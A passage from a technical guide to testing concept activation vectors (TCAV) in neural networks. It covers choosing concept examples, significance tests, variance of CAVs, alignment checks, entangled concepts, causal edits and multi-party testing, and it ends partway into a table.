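Close matching can also make a CAV worse. If almost everything striped in the training data is a zebra or a tiger, striped examples from that data will also share fur, legs and grass. A separate source can supply combinations that the training data lacks, such as striped shirts, tents and fish, so that stripes don't always appear with those other features.

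The concept direction has to be right for the task examples, because the analyst computes concept sensitivities on them. Matching the concept examples to the network's training data is therefore not always appropriate. If a hospital tests a purchased network on its own scans, concept examples that resemble the vendor's training scans may be unsuitable.

The sensible compromise is to choose concept examples that match the task examples in features irrelevant to the question, such as framing, image quality and viewing distance, but that vary in whatever tends to accompany the concept. The user can still choose any concept, but not every picture of it will be suitable. For a zebra classifier, suitable examples of stripes would be ordinary photographs of many striped things.

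### Checking a direction on task images

The most direct check is to label some task images for the concept and see whether the CAV ranks images with the concept above images without it. About 50 of each give a useful estimate. If the true AUC is 80%, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points. This works well for a concept that appears in only some images of the class, such as a ruler in photographs of skin lesions.

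An analyst cannot compare zebra photographs with and without stripes, because practically every zebra has them. The analyst needs other images that resemble the task examples but lack the concept, such as horses photographed in similar surroundings or zebra photographs with the stripes edited out. Horses differ from zebras in other ways too, so edited photographs isolate the effect of stripes better if the editing leaves no visible traces.

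A low AUC can result from either a poor match between the sources or a layer that does not encode the concept in these images. To tell which, the analyst can fit a new classifier to some of the labelled task images and test it on the rest. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) uses this approach for language-model classifiers trained on generated text. Classifiers trained on the evaluation data reached an AUC of 0.98 for all three concepts, so any shortfall came from the generated text, not the model's activations.

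Checking on images that merely seem similar to the task images is no substitute for checking on the task images themselves. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained classifiers to detect from a language model's activations whether its answer was correct. The classifiers transferred well between two collections of mathematics problems but not reliably from logic problems to mathematics.

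Even when the AUC is high, the exact direction is uncertain, as the scene-classifier experiment shows. The difference of means of the labelled task images gives a second CAV for comparison. If both CAVs give similar TCAV scores, the choice of source probably made little difference. The labelled task images should supply the main CAV, with the separate source as the check, if there are enough of them for a stable direction and the concept does not always appear with something else in them.

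The analyst should also repeat the whole test with concept examples and comparison examples from a second source, and compare the scores as well as the cosines. The two checks are best read together:

| AUC on task images | Scores from the two sources | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Agree | Continue with the statistical tests |
| High | Disagree | Compare with a difference of means from task images, and report both scores |
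| Low | Agree | Look for a feature other than the concept that both sources share |
| Low | Disagree | Collect examples closer to the task images, or drop the concept |

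## Telling a concept effect from chance

A linear classifier returns a direction for any two sets of images, even if both are random. The TCAV score for that direction may be far from 0.5, and in a layer with nothing non-linear after it, the score is always 0 or 1. A high score for "striped" therefore means little until the analyst knows the scores of CAVs trained on random images.

### Testing against 0.5

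Kim and colleagues keep the concept examples fixed and repeat the whole test, typically 500 times, with a fresh batch of random comparison images in each run. They expect a meaningful concept to score consistently, and they check this with a two-sided t-test. If s is the number of runs and SD is the standard deviation of their scores,

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (SD / √s)

The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary if the analyst repeated all the runs. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero if the true mean were 0.5.

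Suppose 20 runs have a mean score of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15 / √20 = 0.034, so t = 0.12 / 0.034 = 3.6 and p is about 0.002.

Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, m. They use m = 2, which lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025, and the example still passes. But an analyst who tries 20 concepts in five layers runs 100 tests. At a threshold of 0.025, even a perfect test would flag two or three meaningless concepts on average. Dividing 0.05 by 100 lowers the threshold to 0.0005, and the example no longer passes.

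The test removed a misleading result in GoogLeNet. "Dotted" had a high score for zebras in one middle layer, but the CAVs in that layer failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

### Testing against random CAVs

Later work often replaces 0.5 with a measured baseline. The analyst fits random CAVs, each separating two sets of random images, and compares their scores with the concept's scores. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes this procedure and notes that Ghorbani and colleagues' method also uses it. *Explaining Explainability* fits 30 CAVs per concept and makes random CAVs from pairs of random sets. It then applies Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to have different spreads, and requires p below 0.01 to limit false positives.

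The same 20 concept runs can differ significantly from 0.5 but not from random CAVs. If 20 random CAVs average 0.60, also with a standard deviation of 0.15, the concept's average is only 0.02 higher. The standard error of the difference is √(0.15²/20 + 0.15²/20) = 0.047, so t is 0.4 and p is about 0.7.

A baseline of 0.60 should make the analyst suspicious. Swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3 if no sensitivity is exactly zero. If both sets are fresh draws from one pool, the two orders are equally likely and the average score should approach 0.5, as measured baselines usually do. The average can be higher if a few random sets keep appearing on the same side of the comparison. Sensitivities of exactly zero lower the baseline because the score counts them as not positive.

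### What more random examples achieve

Repeated runs raise the question of how many random images each run needs. Wenkmann and Garreau, in a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, worked out how a CAV varies as the number of random examples, N, grows and the concept examples stay fixed. Their main theorem covers logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, under four conditions:

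- Random examples lie on every side of the concept examples' average in the layer.
- The classifier's offset falls at a steady pace as random examples come to outnumber concept examples.
- The weights settle on a single limiting vector.
- Very large activations are rare. This holds automatically if the activations have an upper limit.

Under the theorem's conditions, the CAV's deviation from its limit, multiplied by √N, approaches a normal distribution. With one more technical condition, the variance of the CAV (the sum of the variances of its entries) falls as 1/N, so ten times as many random examples give a tenth of the variance. Since the third condition already assumes that the CAV converges, the theorem's main contribution is the rate of convergence. Wenkmann and Garreau prove similar results for SVMs, concept activation regions and the difference of means.

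They tested the prediction on four types of data. For images, they used texture concepts and ImageNet classifiers. For tables, they used census records, a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the concepts "male" and "female". For text, they used film reviews and sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For models that combine images and text, they measured how well zebra photographs matched the phrase "a photo of a zebra". At each N from 10 to 300, they fitted 50 CAVs with different random examples and repeated the experiment ten times.

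They report that variance fell roughly as 1/N throughout, but the curves they fitted show large differences between methods. Each curve has the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that remains however large N becomes. For texture concepts in an early block of ResNet-50, the curves give these values:

| Fitting method | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
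| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| SVM | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Using thirty times as many random examples cut the variance by a factor of about 21 for the difference of means, but by only slightly more than a third for the SVM, the default in the original software. The theorem describes behavior as N grows without limit, and 300 examples may be too few to see it with the SVM.

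### Why the score can stay unstable

A steadier CAV does not guarantee a steadier TCAV score, because a task example's sensitivity can still change sign if it is close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the score's variance often fell at first and then levelled off, which they attribute to these borderline examples.

Suppose a task example's sensitivity has a true value μ, and its estimate from N random examples has a standard error of σ/√N. The estimate is positive with probability Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ/σ = 0.01, the sign is positive 54% of the time with 100 random examples, 84% with 10,000 and 98% with 40,000. If μ is exactly zero, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative for any N. The plateau is therefore permanent only for sensitivities whose limit is exactly zero, but for very small ones it can last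 far beyond any practical sample size.

The variance remaining at the plateau differed greatly between settings. In the same ResNet-50 block, with logistic regression, it corresponded to a standard deviation of about 0.04, which would rarely matter. In a hidden layer of the income network, with an SVM, the standard deviation was about 0.23 for "female" and 0.31 for "male". Two runs could then easily fall on opposite sides of 0.5, and Wenkmann and Garreau warn that people could draw different conclusions from the same model.

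For a stable direction, such as one used to steer a model, they recommend using the difference of means and as many random examples as computing resources allow. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. With s independent runs, the variance of the average falls as 1/s, so 20 runs would reduce a standard deviation of 0.31 to 0.07. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs while keeping the total number of random examples fixed took about 1.5 times as long. They advise recalculating the numbers for each new network, layer or implementation.

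### Replacing the yes-or-no vote

Schnoor and colleagues argue that averaging over several CAVs is the wrong remedy. If the number of images is fixed, more runs leave fewer images for each, so every CAV becomes noisier and the expected score moves towards 0.5. Suppose a CAV fitted to all the images gives a task example a positive sensitivity in 98% of repetitions. If the images are split into ten batches, a CAV fitted to one batch gives a positive sensitivity only 74% of the time, and the averaged score understates the evidence. They call the averaged score underconfident, in contrast to the overconfident score from a single CAV.

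Their alternative, α-TCAV, fits one CAV to all the images and gives each task example a partial vote. If S_i is the sensitivity of task example i and τ_i is its standard error, then

t_i = S_i / τ_i

α-TCAV score = average over the task examples of Φ(κ t_i)

The number κ controls how sharply the vote changes as the sensitivity crosses zero. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior information about the sensitivity. As κ grows, the votes approach 0 or 1 and the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score. Setting κ = 1/√(s − 1) reproduces the expected result of averaging s runs.

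Four task examples show the difference:

| t_i | Ordinary vote | Vote with κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.62 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Score** | **0.75** | **0.43** |

The only clear evidence is the strongly negative sensitivity, and the α-TCAV score falls below 0.5. The ordinary score instead suggests that the concept usually raises the class output.

The standard error is easy to calculate when the concept vector is a difference of means. The analyst takes the dot product of the task example's gradient with the activations of each concept example and each comparison example. If these products have variance A among the M concept examples and variance B among the N comparison examples, the standard error τ is given by τ² = A/M + B/N. This includes the error from using a limited number of concept examples, which repeated runs with the same concept examples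 cannot measure.

Schnoor and colleagues prove that, for normal errors with known covariance, the α-TCAV score with κ = 1/√(s − 1) has the same expected value as the average of s runs and no larger variance. For a task example with no true sensitivity, the variance is about a third lower. They also tested the method on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 40, 160 or 400 images per CAV. The ordinary score varied most, and α-TCAV with this κ varied least. The methods ranked the concepts in almost the same order, so α-TCAV mainly changes how much confidence a score indicates.

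### Choosing between runs and partial votes

The two papers agree that a CAV's variance falls as 1/N, that counting signs makes the score unstable, and that averaging reduces this instability. Schnoor and colleagues point out, though, that the 1/s rule ignores the extra noise in smaller batches. On the birds, the variance of every score, including the ordinary one, kept falling up to 400 images, but generally more slowly than 1/N, so the plateau is a risk only in some settings.

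Wenkmann and Garreau disagree with Schnoor and colleagues about how to use a limited supply of images, partly because their aims differ. Wenkmann and Garreau want a score that changes little between repetitions. Stability alone is a weak standard, since a method that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly stable. Schnoor and colleagues also want the score to reflect the right degree of confidence.

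But their comparison is somewhat unfair to the usual practice, because their proof gives each batch only its share of the concept examples, whereas Kim and colleagues reuse the full concept set in every run. Random photographs are also often plentiful, and averaging is reasonable then because an analyst can add runs without making each one smaller. α-TCAV makes more sense when comparison images are scarce, as in a small clinical collection.

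A score with κ = 1 also depends on the amount of data. If μ/σ is 0.1, the expected evidence is t = 1 with 100 images and t = 2 with 400, which correspond to votes of 0.84 and 0.98. The concept's effect is the same in both cases, so an analyst who reports this score should also report the number of images and the average sensitivity.

### What a significant result leaves untested

The t-test also depends on the number of runs. With a mean score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.15, t is 0.6 after 20 runs and 3.0 after 500. The extra runs make a negligible difference from 0.5 statistically significant, so the mean score and its confidence interval are more informative than the p-value.

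A more serious problem is that every run reuses the same concept examples. If an analyst calls 50 random photographs a concept and compares them with 50 fresh random photographs in each run, the fixed set's average activations will differ slightly from those of the whole pool by chance, and this difference will enter every CAV. In a layer where each CAV scores 0 or 1, and assuming that CAVs are computed as a difference of means and errors are normal, the pretend concept's long-run mean score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A t-test against 0.5 would call about 65% of pretend concepts significant after 30 runs and about 91% after 500. Comparing a concept's scores with those of random CAVs does not solve this, because the concept's scores still vary only with the comparison images.

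Pfau and colleagues found similar results when they tested textures on "great white shark" and colours on "apron", classes that seem unrelated to those concepts. TCAV's t-test found a significant effect in 100% of cases, even after a Bonferroni correction. Pfau and colleagues explain that the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless directions vary.

They propose a permutation test instead. The analyst shuffles the labels marking which images show the concept, refits the classifier and scores the new direction, and repeats this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled directions that score at least as far from 0.5 as the real concept. With this test and a Bonferroni correction, their own method had no false positives on either class. The test may not be the only reason, because their method also measures the effect of a larger step along the CAV, and many of the TCAV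 results for sharks remained significant under a stricter test.

In a layer where every CAV scores 0 or 1, a permutation test of the ordinary score is useless because all the shuffled scores are as extreme as the real one. The analyst can compare average sensitivities instead.

The same idea works with repeated runs. The analyst draws 99 random sets of the same size as the concept set, treats each as a pretend concept and runs it against the same comparison sets as the real one. If at most four of the 99 have a mean score at least as far from 0.5 as the real concept's, p is at most 0.05. When CAVs are computed as a difference of means, the software needs to average each set only once, so each extra CAV takes little more computation than a subtraction.

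These tests guard against chance differences but not against a badly chosen concept set. If the concept examples are close-ups of striped fabric and the network responds only to the close-up framing, "striped" can still pass every test, and more runs with the same pictures will only lower the p-value.

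## Checking what the direction and the score mean

A CAV named "striped" can pass every significance test without representing stripes. An analyst can conclude that a network uses stripes to recognise zebras only if the CAV captures stripes themselves and the zebra logit responds to stripes. Either condition can fail on its own. If the CAV points mainly towards grass, a high score may correctly show that the logit responds to grass, even though the CAV is labelled "striped". A low score is correct if the CAV captures stripes well but the network relies on the animal's outline.

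The fitting method, the position of the concept in the frame and the choice of comparison examples can each make a CAV point in a direction that doesn't match its concept. The checks below can catch such errors whatever their cause.

### What a classifier can learn without the concept

Analysts usually judge a CAV by how accurately its classifier recognises the concept in new images, but a classifier can be accurate without using the concept. If 90% of horse photographs show grass and 20% of other photographs do, a classifier that detects only grass will correctly label 85% of a balanced test set.

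*Probing the Probes* tests how serious this problem is by building classifiers that are wrong on purpose. The researchers used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For each object, they took four steps:

1. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression to 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. They ran this classifier on further images without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them.
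3. They fitted a second classifier, using the 50 false alarms as concept examples and the original 50 images without the object as comparison examples.
4. They tested both classifiers on the same held-out images, half with the object and half without.

The second "horse" classifier therefore had no images labelled as showing a horse. Across the 148 objects, these second classifiers still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two CAVs for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (an angle of about 52°), compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room.

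The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object. An accuracy of 81% doesn't prove that a CAV is good, since a direction found without the object does nearly as well. The similarity between the two directions is weaker evidence, because the second was fitted to images that the ordinary classifier had wrongly flagged. Even if the ordinary classifier's direction were exactly right, those images would be the ones that happened to lie far along it, and a classifier fitted to them would find much the same direction again. The researchers had to change the images to find out what the ordinary classifier relies on.

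### Measuring alignment

*Probing the Probes* proposes three measures of concept alignment, the degree to which a CAV captures the intended concept. One of these, hard accuracy, is the classifier's accuracy on test images with new backgrounds taken from random images without the concept. Grass is then no more common behind horses than elsewhere, so the grass detector's accuracy would fall from 85% to 50%.

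The segmentation score uses the labelled outline of each object. A linear classifier adds up evidence from every position in the activation grid, and the evidence from one position is

b / (number of positions) + sum over channels of v × a

where v and a are the weight and activation of each channel at that position, and b is the classifier's offset. The score is the share of all positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline.

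The last measure, augmentation robustness, tests whether the CAV responds to changes that leave the concept intact, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If such a change moves the activations by Δa, then

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δa| / ‖Δa‖

where ‖Δa‖ is the length of the movement. The measure equals 1 if the activations always move at right angles to the CAV. However, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles in a layer with 100,352 activations, so a random direction would score about 0.997. The CAVs from logistic regression scored between 0.938 and 0.989. High robustness therefore means little unless the CAV also detects the concept.

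The other two measures are more informative:

| How the researchers fitted the CAV | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Matching the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Logistic regression, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
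| Difference of means, same weights at every position | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Matching the outline, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With new backgrounds, logistic regression was only five percentage points better than guessing. Some of the loss may come from the network, which might struggle to recognise a small object pasted into an unfamiliar scene. Even the classifiers trained on outlines reached only 61%. The segmentation scores should be compared with the object's share of the image, because evidence spread evenly over the image would give 16% for an object that fills 16% of it. Despite these caveats, ordinary classifiers consistently depend heavily on the background, and using the same weights at every position helps a little.

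The difference of means did worst on hard accuracy, although it was the better choice for avoiding the misleading weights that classifiers can produce. Both can be true because a difference of means still includes any background that is more common among the concept examples.

### What a larger set changes

The researchers also varied the size of the training sets from 10 to 250 images of each kind. Logistic regression became steadily more accurate as the sets grew, on both ordinary and new backgrounds. The difference of means did well with small sets but did not improve with larger ones.

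They explain the contrast with a feature that appears in 99 of 100 concept examples. The one exception hardly affects an average, but a classifier can move its boundary to accommodate it. Adding images therefore helps most when they include exceptions, such as horses indoors and grass without horses. The false alarms from step 2 are easy to collect and useful as comparison examples, because they show what the classifier confuses with the concept. The analyst should first remove any that contain the concept but lack its label.

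Mapping the evidence at each position in an image can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. Such maps showed that the "building" CAV often responded to the upper corners. The researchers suspect that it was detecting sky, a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. This was hard to see from sorted images or synthesised pictures. The response to the corners was much weaker when the weights were the same at every position.

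### When two concepts share a direction

A CAV is entangled with a second concept if images showing that concept also tend to lie further along the CAV. *Explaining Explainability* studies how this affects scores by training three networks on versions of Elements, the synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. The versions differed only in the link between "red" and "triangle":

| Version | Link | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" CAVs |
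|---|---|---|
| 1 | All combinations equally likely | No positive association |
| 2 | Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| 3 | Red and triangle always occur together | Almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

The researchers then tested the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In version 1, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In version 2, "red" had high scores too. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so the researchers think the network probably didn't use redness. They attribute the high scores for "red" to the overlap between the CAVs.

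Even a slight overlap with another concept can give a CAV's sensitivity the wrong sign. Suppose the "red" CAV has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the pure triangle direction, and the rest of it, with length 0.98, is purely red. If the logit rises by 5 per unit of "triangle" and falls by 0.5 per unit of "red", the sensitivity is 0.2 × 5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, which is positive even though redness lowers the logit.

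Perfect accuracy shows that the network can classify correctly without redness, but redness might still raise the logit. In version 2, everything red was a triangle, so a network could reasonably have learned to treat red as extra evidence for a triangle. Recolouring the striped triangles and measuring the logit would show whether redness raises it.

Concept examples from another source, such as red squares and red circles, would remove the association between red and triangles from the images. The network may still have learned to produce triangle-like activations for anything red.

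CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts, such as two colours, often had negative similarities to each other. A "red" CAV then also means "not blue" and "not green", and the score for "red" could be high because blue lowers the output.

### Known answers: dogs and captions

To find out whether the score reflects what a network uses, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. *Probing the Probes* uses an easy case, an ImageNet classifier with 117 dog-breed classes, which a "dog" direction should raise more than the other classes. Using dog photographs as inputs, the researchers computed a score for each of the 1,000 classes. The breeds scored around 0.7 and most other classes scored close to 0.5, whichever method the researchers used to fit the CAV. So even CAVs with poor hard accuracy carried some of the right information. However, several late layers showed no clear rise for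 dog breeds. The researchers attribute this to poor alignment in those layers, since linear classifiers generally do well in late layers.

Kim and colleagues created a harder case with their captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words, and used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions as an approximate ground truth.

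They fitted "image" CAVs to photographs of each class, and "caption" CAVs to pictures in which they kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels. For cabs, all four networks did well without captions and had high "image" scores. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the "image" score.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is only a matching trend in four networks and two reported classes. Captions are also an unusually clean concept because the researchers could isolate them pixel by pixel, which nobody can do with stripes and fur. In the related study, 50 people read saliency maps correctly 52% of the time. The participants never saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't establish that people understand TCAV better. It does show how little the maps helped, because whenever one of the two kinds of map conveyed the right answer, the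 other failed to.

### Known answers: edited restaurant reviews

Text allows a more direct test, since people can rewrite a sentence to change one thing. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing only the treatment of food, service, ambiance or noise in each edit. An editor might turn praise for the food into a complaint, or remove any mention of it. The final collection had 15,089 texts, and for 99% of the edits, most of the people who checked the edit agreed that it had achieved its goal.

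The researchers trained several language models to predict a review's rating from one to five stars. The true effect of a concept on a model is the difference between the model's outputs for two versions of the same review that differ in that concept. For one of the models, BERT, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.75.

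Abraham and colleagues then asked how well various methods could predict these effects. Each effect is a list of changes in the probabilities of the five ratings. For TCAV, they used a list of the concept sensitivities of the five ratings for each review, instead of counting signs over a class. The table gives the average cosine distance between predicted and true effects, where 0 means the same direction, 1 a right angle and 2 the opposite direction:

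| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Comparison with a similar real review | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

TCAV did no better than random guesses with any of the four models. A simple baseline did much better by finding another review with the desired combination of opinions and using the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews as its prediction.

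The set-up put TCAV at a disadvantage. Abraham and colleagues fitted the "food" CAV to separate reviews that mention the food from those that don't, so it didn't distinguish good food from bad. TCAV also had no information about which edit was made. Suppose a review doesn't mention noise. One editor adds praise for the quiet, and another adds a complaint about the noise. TCAV must make the same prediction for both edits, even if their effects are opposite. If that prediction is at a cosine distance of 0.3 from one effect, it is at a distance of 1.7 from the other, and the average of the two distances is always 1.

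Lack of information about the edit only partly explains TCAV's poor result, because INLP also lacked it and still matched the best methods on BERT. INLP repeatedly fits linear classifiers for a concept and removes their directions from the activations. A fairer test of TCAV would fit CAVs to separate praise from complaints and examine whole classes. *CEBaB* does show that concept sensitivities from a "mentions food" CAV cannot predict what happens when someone changes the opinion of the food. The same problem could affect any analysis whose concept examples and comparison examples differ in something other than the change of interest.

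### Testing concepts together

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) object to testing concepts one at a time in *ICON decomposition*, because in most collections concepts are correlated with each other and with the outcome. If a network that diagnoses a disease from brain scans relies on sex, a separate test of income may also come out positive, only because income and sex are correlated among the people scanned.

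Suppose one activation depends entirely on sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Income alone explains 0.6² = 36% of the activation's variance across people. Once the calculation includes sex, income explains no additional variance.

Rane and colleagues built their method, ICON, on this idea. The analyst needs a set of images, each labelled for every concept and for the outcome. ICON first uses partial least squares to find combinations of labels and combinations of activations that vary together. It then ranks the labels within each combination by weight and adds them to a regression in that order. ICON credits each label only with variance that higher-ranked labels have not explained. It also reports the share of variance that none of the labels explains.

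Giving shared variance to the strongest label is a convention that reduces false alarms but underrates weaker concepts. If the activation were 0.6 × sex + 0.4 × income, with both on the same scale, entering sex first would credit sex with 87% of the variance and income with 13%, although the weight on sex is only 1.5 times the weight on income.

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on artificial images with 100 possible concepts, only 15 of which could influence the network. They measured error by comparing each concept's estimated share of the total importance with its true share. An error of 0 is an exact match, and 1 is complete disagreement. In the two hidden layers tested, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 compared with 0.15). The researchers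 acknowledge that CAV scores were never meant to be shares of variance, so part of the CAV scores' error comes from the difference in scale.

In the next test, Rane and colleagues took a set of skin-lesion photographs, added the dark frame of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a network on each version. As the networks' reliance on the frame grew, ICON's estimate of the frame's importance in the final output rose from about 0% to 43%.

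They then analysed the network that had never seen the frame, using test images in which the frame was increasingly common among melanomas. ICON gave the frame less than 1% of the total importance throughout. The estimate from ordinary linear classifiers rose to as much as 12%, and the estimates from two kinds of TCAV score stayed high. In a similar test with a timestamp, TCAV with a difference of means gave about 9%, and TCAV with classifier weights fluctuated between 0.5% and 11%. An equal share among the 18 listed concepts and outcomes would have been 5.6%.

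These results support the case against isolated tests, with two qualifications. Rane and colleagues assumed that the right answer was zero because the network had never seen the artefact, but an unfamiliar black ring could still affect a melanoma logit. They also made this comparison in the last two layers, where few or no non-linear operations follow and a TCAV score is least informative.

TCAV's second stage measures how the output responds to a change along the concept direction, so Rane and colleagues' criticism that CAV methods only test whether a layer encodes a concept is also too broad. The false alarms arise because that direction may include correlated concepts. ICON reports which labels vary with the activations, not how the output responds, and Rane and colleagues advise confirming its findings with other tests.

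The researchers applied ICON to two networks that analyse brain scans, with 30 candidate concepts each. One network identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and ICON identified sex as the main influence. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The other network predicted age. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its output to age itself and almost nothing to the other concepts, while ordinary linear classifiers also ranked employment status and sex highly. Two further tests found no evidence that the network depended on either, although only one of the tests could be run for employment status. The researchers did not include CAVs in the brain-scan comparison.

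ICON is difficult to use with separately drawn concept examples because it needs every image labelled for every concept, whereas a set of striped fabrics has only one label. Rane and colleagues found that about 250 labelled images were enough in their simulation. An analyst with that many labelled task images could use ICON to check TCAV results, preferably with images in which the suspected concept and the outcome are only weakly correlated. If the correlation is stronger, ICON may attribute variance to the outcome that is due to the concept.

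### Changing the concept itself

All of these correlations leave the same doubt, which is whether the output would change if the concept did. The direct way to find out is to edit the task examples. For zebra photographs with the stripes edited out,

effect of stripes = average of (logit with stripes − logit without stripes)

The same edits also test the CAV. The difference between the activations with and without stripes gives the direction that represents stripes in the layer for these animals, and the analyst can compare it with the CAV. If the logit falls but the CAV is at right angles to the change in activations, the network uses stripes but the CAV doesn't capture them. If the CAV matches the change but the logit stays the same, the layer encodes stripes but the network doesn't use them. The edit and the concept sensitivity can also give opposite signs for the effect of stripes even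 if the CAV is accurate, because the edit removes the whole concept, while the sensitivity describes only a small step.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) base the entire explanation on such edits in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. They combine the network with a causal model of how features affect each other and an image generator that changes chosen features. One example uses a network that classifies celebrities' faces as young or not. Adding glasses to photographs of two people did not change the network's answer for either of them. Giving them grey hair changed its answer for the man.

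The causal model matters because changing one feature in the world often changes others. In this model, making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. An analyst testing whether the network responds to wrinkles should keep the hair as it is, but one testing how the network's answer would change as people age should let the hair change too. The two edits can give different results, both correct, because they answer different questions.

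The method depends on the quality of the edits and on the causal model. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to help decide which features cause which, and they acknowledge that no amount of data can fully verify a causal model. An analyst testing a single concept, such as stripes, can manage without a causal model but still has to make sure that the edits leave no traces. Editing something irrelevant in the same way, such as a patch of the background, shows how much the editing itself affects the logit.

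### Cues that nobody suspects

A concept test covers only the concepts that someone supplies. If a skin-cancer network relies on the colour cast of one clinic's camera, tests for rulers, dark corners and ink marks could all correctly come out negative and leave the real problem undiscovered. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues raised this concern in the title of a 2022 paper, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Rane and colleagues also cite the paper for the opposite error, in which a method rates a concept as important only because it is correlated with the outcome.

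ICON's unexplained share is a partial warning that the concept list may be incomplete. For the network that predicts age, 22% of the variation in the output had no linear relation to age or any of the 30 concepts. The network may use something missing from the list, or it may combine listed concepts in a non-linear way. ICON can't distinguish between these possibilities or identify what is missing.

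In TCAV's defence, Kim and colleagues presented it as a way to test hypotheses. Some of their tests began with a specific suspicion, such as that image classifiers were sensitive to gender and race. They found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and they confirmed an earlier report that linked ping-pong balls to a particular race. A hospital worried that a model relies on rulers, or a regulator worried that one relies on sex, also has a specific question that a concept test is well suited to answer.

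This defence is sound as long as nobody concludes from a series of negative tests that the network has no problems. To identify new problems to test for, an analyst needs other methods, such as studying the network's mistakes, mapping which parts of an input it relies on, or using an algorithm that proposes concepts. TCAV can then test the ideas these methods produce.

### The checks in order of cost

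The first three checks below need no labelled task images, and an analyst should complete them before calculating TCAV scores. Passing them makes the CAV more credible but provides no evidence that the network uses the concept. Anyone who intends to act on a result, such as by withdrawing a network, should also edit the concept in the task examples. Retraining is the most demanding check and produces a different network, so its results are better evidence about the training data than about the original network.

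| Check | What it needs | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images | Images already set aside | The layer does not encode the concept along one direction, or the example sets are unsuitable |
| Comparison with CAVs for related concepts and likely companions, such as grass | A few more sets of examples | The CAV is entangled, and its score may belong to another concept |
| Sorted images and maps of the evidence | Time to look through them | The CAV responds to the background, the framing or another visible feature |
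| Accuracy with new backgrounds | Object outlines and simple editing | The classifier depends on the setting, or the network cannot recognise the pasted object |
| Joint analysis of several concepts | A few hundred task images labelled for every concept | Other concepts or the outcome may account for the apparent effect |
| Editing the concept in the task examples | Careful edits and a control edit | If the logit stays the same, the network does not use the concept in these images; if the activations move at right angles to the CAV, the direction is wrong |
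| Retraining on data in which concept and outcome are unrelated | The training data and a new training run | If accuracy holds up, good performance does not require the concept, although the original network may still have used it |

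## When the network, the concept examples and the task data have different owners

In most of the examples so far, one analyst had the network and all the images. But a hospital may want to test a grading network it bought from a company, using pictures of eye disease that a university clinic labelled. Such a test has up to four parties. The *network owner* controls the trained network. The *concept supplier* provides the concept examples and often the comparison examples. The *holder of the task data* has the images whose predictions need explaining, and the *analyst* runs the test and reports the result. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

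### What has to pass between them

| Step | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
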